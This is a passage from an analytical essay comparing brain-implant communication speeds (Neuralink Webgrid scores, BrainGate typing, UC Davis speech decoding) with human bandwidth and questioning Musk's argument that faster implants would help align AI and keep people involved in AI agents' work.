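Angle accepts that conscious behaviour runs at 10 to 50 bits per second, and says that everything a person wanted to do would fit through a telephone modem from 1959. But he disagrees about what this means for implants. He points out that a speed camera has to take a sharp picture of a car to read a number plate only a few characters long. Likewise, an implant may have to record a great deal of brain activity to find out which word someone means. Angle has a commercial interest in implants, but the point is sound. It also explains why adding electrodes can make an implant much more accurate without increasing how much its user wants to say.

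His other reply is that people care about more than getting a task done. He imagines a fairground game in which a player throws a basketball into the left hoop on seeing a cat and the right hoop on seeing a dog. Each decision carries one bit of information. A blind and paralysed player could hear "cat", answer "left" and have a robot throw the ball, but would miss the fun. Zheng and Meister had suggested that most paralysed people could dictate text and steer a robot with a few spoken commands. Angle answers that many of them want to move the arm themselves. This is a good reason to build implants with high data rates, but it has little to do with keeping AI under control.

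Angle's company, Paradromics, goes further than he does. Its *Why Brain Speed Doesn't Limit BCI Potential* asserts that people could not manage the simplest daily tasks if conscious decisions really ran at ten bits per second. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains that they could, because a few slow decisions can set off a lot of fast, intricate movement. Someone solving a Rubik's cube makes only a few choices each second, such as which face to turn next, and practised movements, reflexes, touch and the cube's own mechanism handle the rest.

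Boxuan Jiang, a biomedical engineer at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, also separates three meanings of "bandwidth": the amount of signal an implant records (the device data rate), the number of different brain states a computer can tell apart in that signal, and how much the person chooses to say and recognises as their own. Each may rise much more slowly than the one before, so a thousand times as many electrodes need not mean a thousand times as much expression.

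Reading a brain state is different from receiving a message. For example, a word may be active in someone's brain because they are about to say it, but also because they are reading it, imagining it or deciding to keep it to themselves. An implant that sent every such word would be fast, but users would soon want it removed because it would send words they didn't mean to share. The user therefore has to confirm what is sent, which takes time. If a computer drafts eight replies from someone's brain activity and they pick one, their choice conveys three bits, however long the reply is.

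Jiang leaves open whether people have a stream of thought faster than their output. The measured rates come from people using ordinary bodies and tools, so they can't rule it out. But Jiang gives a reason to doubt that it is faster by orders of magnitude. Brains evolved to run bodies, and although mammal brains have grown several thousandfold, the timing of their rhythms has hardly changed. One suggestion, still speculative, is that muscles set the pace, since a brain gains little by sending commands faster than the body can carry them out. To show that Musk is right about the inner stream, someone would have to send thoughts much faster than speech and then confirm that they had meant what was sent.

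## The argument in use from 2024 to 2026: implants, AI agents and alignment

After Neuralink's first human implant in January 2024, step 3 of Musk's argument could be compared with results. He had promised that a neural interface would speed up output by orders of magnitude. As of late 2026, the best implants move a cursor slightly faster than most people do with a mouse, and they let people who cannot speak produce words about as fast as an average typist. None conveys language as fast as ordinary speech.

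### Scoring a cursor

Neuralink tests its users with a game called Webgrid. One cell of a grid lights up, the player moves the cursor there and clicks, and then another cell lights up. The score in bits per second is

B = log₂(N − 1) × max(Sc − Si, 0) ÷ t

N is the number of cells, Sc and Si are the numbers of correct and incorrect selections, and t is the time in seconds. Each wrong click cancels a right one, so clicking wildly doesn't raise the score. *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*, an explainer on the fan site ElonX, traces the formula to Krishna Shenoy's group at Stanford.

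Bliss Chapman, a former Neuralink engineer, holds the company's record for an ordinary mouse, at 17.1 bits per second. On a grid of 35 by 35 cells, each correct selection counts for log₂ 1,224, or about 10.3 bits. Chapman said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the score took about 100 correct selections a minute.

Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, was the first person to receive the implant. According to Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* (2024), he scored 4.6 in his first research session and later reached 8.0, against about 10 for the company's engineers with a mouse. In between, some of the threads that carry the electrodes pulled out of his brain and his score fell. Neuralink recovered the loss by improving its software. ElonX reports that in June 2024, 133 days after his surgery, he reached 9.51 with only about 15 per cent of his electrodes working. Arbaugh therefore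 got faster with fewer working electrodes, whereas Urban's post had mostly assumed that faster expression would come from adding more.

The latest record also came from software. An implant's signals drift over time, so the decoder, the program that turns them into commands, loses accuracy. Łysoń (2026) reports in *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* that Neuralink's users had been spending about 55 minutes a week recalibrating it. The company trained a model on more than 50,000 hours of its users' brain signals, without labels for what they were trying to do, to find patterns that stay stable. Some users then needed ten minutes of calibration a week instead of ten a day. In one experiment, a decoder still worked about 20 months after its last calibration. Combining recordings from different people has not yet improved live control, so a new user can't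 simply start with a ready-made model.

With the new decoder, a participant known as P15 scored 11.32 bits per second, up from the company's previous best of 10.39. Neuralink says P15 is faster than most able-bodied people. That is plausible, since Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) gives 8 to 10 as the usual range with a mouse. Chapman is still about 50% faster than P15. In *Рекорд мозга* (2026), Antipov warns that laboratories' records are hard to compare because they use different tasks and ways of counting.

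P15's Webgrid score of 11.32 bits per second also does not mean that P15 communicates faster than Zheng and Meister's expert typist, at ten bits per second. Webgrid picks its targets at random, so each hit on a 35 by 35 grid counts for about ten bits, whereas a letter of English counts for about one because English is so predictable. On that grid, P15's score means about 66 hits a minute. If each hit picked a letter, P15 would write 13 words per minute, which is 1.1 bits per second of English. A real on-screen keyboard has fewer and larger keys, which are quicker to hit. With 30 keys, the same score would mean about 28 words per minute, still below the average of 36 for volunteers typing on phones.

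### Letters and words

Justin Jude and colleagues at BrainGate, a US research collaboration, trained a decoder for a brain implant to recognise which finger a paralysed person is trying to move, so that the person can type without a cursor. Picking letters with a cursor is "far slower than being able to access any key at any time", Jude says in Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*. The faster of two participants reached 22 words per minute, or 81 per cent of the average for able-bodied smartphone users of his age, according to the blog Live in the Future. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group where Jude works, reports an error rate of 1.6 per cent. The previous record for an implant in this part of the brain, about 18 words per minute, was set in 2021 with imagined handwriting.

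Speech implants are faster. In 2023 a Stanford team led by Francis Willett decoded attempted speech at 62 words per minute, but got about a quarter of the words wrong when using a large vocabulary. The strongest evidence that such a device can work in daily life comes from a University of California, Davis implant used by Casey Harrell, who has the paralysing disease ALS. NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* reports that he used it for more than 3,800 hours over almost 23 months. The Executive Brief's *UC Davis proves an ALS brain implant can speak with 99% accuracy* gives his average speed as 56 words per minute.

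The 99 per cent figure, which also appears in Constantin (2026), in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, makes the device sound more reliable than it was in daily use. Harrell rated 79 per cent of more than 180,000 sentences as correct or mostly correct and corrected another 13 per cent. If 99 per cent is the share of words decoded correctly, about one in ten of his sentences, which averaged eleven words, would contain a mistake. His ratings suggest the everyday error rate was higher.

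The table converts these speeds to bits per second by Zheng and Meister's method.

| Method | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined handwriting, 2021 | 18 | 1.5 |
| Imagined finger typing, 2026 | 22 | 1.8 |
| Phone typing, average volunteer | 36 | 3.0 |
| Keyboard typing, average volunteer | 52 | 4.3 |
| Harrell's speech implant, 2026 | 56 | 4.7 |
| Narration | 160 | 13 |

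Harrell's implant enormously helps someone who has lost the ability to speak clearly, and he works full time with it. But at 56 words per minute, it would be nearly two-thirds slower than speech for someone who can talk. Even Harrell was not sending words most of the time. The Executive Brief reports that he sent nearly two million words, which would take about 600 of his 3,800 hours at that speed. He presumably spent much of the rest listening, thinking or making corrections.

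The companies publicize much higher numbers. Paradromics advertises more than 200 bits per second, based on a test in sheep. The company played the sheep tones, with five tones standing for each letter, and decoded the letters from their brain activity. This shows that the implant can pick up information very quickly, but the sheep weren't trying to communicate.

### Two forecasts

Musk told Urban in April 2017 that people without disabilities might be using an interface in eight to ten years (between April 2025 and April 2027). He said the timing depended heavily on when regulators gave approval and on how well the devices worked in people with disabilities. Neuralink had 21 trial participants in January 2026, most of them people with paralysis, according to IBTimes UK's *Musk Announces Neuralink With 3X Capability*. By late June it had 26, according to Basenor's *Neuralink Shows Trial Participants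 Driving Wheelchairs With Their Minds*.

Musk's own safety standard makes the forecast almost certain to fail. He told Fridman in August 2024 that Neuralink could consider augmenting healthy people once thousands of patients had used the device for years at minimal risk. Even if thousands received it tomorrow, those years would run well past April 2027. The conditions he attached to the forecast partly excuse a miss, but the devices have worked well in people with disabilities, which was one of those conditions. His estimate has also changed. In 2018 he said about a decade, and in 2024, when Fridman asked when he could get an implant himself, Musk said "probably less than 10 years".

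In the same interview he predicted that within five years, by August 2029, Neuralink would go from about ten bits per second to 100, then 1,000, and "maybe" a megabit (a million bits) per second. To reach a megabit, P15's record would have to rise about 88,000-fold. The best score has risen 19 per cent since June 2024, and at that rate of growth, reaching a megabit would take about 150 years.

Progress could speed up, but probably not on Webgrid. Chapman guessed that the task's limit is between 20 and 40 bits per second, because players still have to see the target and react to it. To reach a megabit per second, people would have to send something different, such as mental pictures.

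When Musk spoke, Neuralink's implant was already collecting about 200 megabits per second from the brain and could send about one megabit per second to a phone or computer by Bluetooth. These are the device's data rates, but Musk was clearly talking about how fast a person could communicate, because he said a megabit would be faster than anyone could type or speak.

### Talking to a tree

Fridman asked whether Neuralink was the best current approach to AI safety. Musk said it "may help" but wouldn't call it a panacea. He argued that people's slow output weakens the link between human wishes and AI. Someone might want to make a plant happy, he said, but the plant is "not saying a lot". He said a person would be like a tree to an AI that communicates at terabits (trillions of bits) per second, and even in the "most benign scenario" the AI would get bored waiting for a few words. He thought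 implants could make human output a thousand to a million times faster, or more, and that this would "better align collective human will with AI".

He repeated the argument to Chinese state television on 23 September 2026. According to a summary on a Chinese business site, 每经网's *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026), he said that communication would be too slow even with a friendly AI that wanted to serve people, and that any technology that speeds up human communication will improve alignment. He put peak human bandwidth at about 100 bits per second, which is ten times the figure he gave in Dubai for phone typing and higher than any rate in Zheng and Meister's table. He also admitted that current devices are far from the bandwidth he has in mind, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克：下一个10年押注人类带宽* (2026).

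In the 2017 version of the argument, the danger was that a separate AI would turn on people. In the newer version, an AI may be willing to help but not know what people want. This is a better argument in one way, because it explains what higher bandwidth is for, which is to tell the AI what people want. But it does little to address the original danger, since knowing what people want doesn't make an AI safer if it doesn't care.

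Musk's point about boredom is weak. Computers already wait a long time between keystrokes, relative to their speed, and do other work in the meantime. Boredom is a feature of animal minds, and Musk gives no reason to expect it in an AI. A more serious worry is that a fast AI may have to act before anyone can answer its question, and would then have to guess their answer.

Sending answers faster may not help an AI guess what people want if they need time to think about each answer. Suppose a couple asks an AI to design a house, and it could draw about a million different designs. Twenty well-chosen yes/no questions are enough to pick out one, as in the game of Twenty Questions. At ten bits per second, the couple can send all twenty answers in two seconds. But they need a minute to think about each question, such as whether to give up a bedroom for a bigger kitchen. The whole process therefore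 takes twenty minutes and two seconds, and a megabit-per-second implant would shorten it by only about two seconds.

It would save more if one of them had in mind a staircase that, like Musk's bouquet, was easier to picture than to describe. An implant might also detect unease about a design before either of them could explain it, although they might not want that. But on many important questions people haven't made up their minds.

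Musk's plant comparison also leaves out that gardeners can keep plants healthy by looking at the leaves, feeling the soil and remembering what worked last year. An AI can similarly learn about people from what they write and choose, and from how they react to its mistakes. "Collective human will" is a harder problem than an individual's wishes, because people disagree. If a couple disagree about their kitchen, a faster link will reveal the disagreement sooner but won't resolve it.

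### When the machine does hours of work

Others in the AI industry have also complained about slow human output. In December 2025 Alexander Embiricos, who leads product development for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, said on Lenny's Podcast that human typing speed was an underappreciated limit on progress towards AGI. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, such as writing and testing a program. Embiricos proposed building agents that are useful with less prompting, rather than implants. He said that people's slowness in reviewing the agents' work was another bottleneck.

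Merge Labs does want to build a new interface. Sam Altman co-founded the company, which launched in January 2026 with money from OpenAI. It says it aims to bridge biological and artificial intelligence to increase people's abilities and agency, and it hopes to reach neurons with molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes. Its aim is close to steps 3 and 4 of Musk's argument, but the company can pursue it without believing step 5, that merging makes AI less likely to turn on people.

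The word "merge" can also make existing implants sound more advanced than they are. Vance writes that Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain", but his implant records signals and sends them to a computer, where software interprets them. In 2024 the link worked only in that direction.

Engineers have achieved a lot with limited data from the brain by having software guess the rest, as Regalado said in 2017 that they could. Neuralink's software enlarges small buttons when a user seems to be heading for them, and its newest cursor jumps to the target it predicts the user wants. The investment research firm Contrary Research describes a wearable device from the University of California, Los Angeles, that combines weak signals from outside the skull with a camera. An AI infers what the user is trying to do and helps a robot arm or cursor do it more efficiently.

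AI agents take this much further, because a short request can set off hours of work. The person then has to read the result and judge its quality, which can easily take longer than writing the request.

Suppose someone asks an agent for a report on whether their town should build a new bridge. The request is 180 words long, and the report is 11,900. Reading the report takes 50 minutes at 238 words per minute, the usual speed for non-fiction. Checking its 20 most important claims, at three minutes each, takes another hour.

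| How the person sends the request | Sending | Reading and checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing on a phone | 5 min | 110 min | 115 min |
| Typing on a keyboard | 3.5 min | 110 min | 113.5 min |
| Dictating | 1 min | 110 min | 111 min |
| An infinitely fast implant | 0 min | 110 min | 110 min |

The perfect implant saves about 4 per cent of the person's time compared with a phone, and about 1 per cent compared with dictation, which needs no surgery. To save much more, it would have to speed up reading and judgement, and none of the results above suggests that an implant can do that.

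The balance changes if the results are easy to check. Someone who runs ten coding agents at once, with automatic tests to catch their mistakes, may well spend most of the day writing instructions, in which case Embiricos's point about typing speed holds. It also holds for someone who trusts the bridge report without checking it, since they can ask for another one immediately. They will get more done, but the AI will work with less human involvement, which Musk wanted the implant to prevent.
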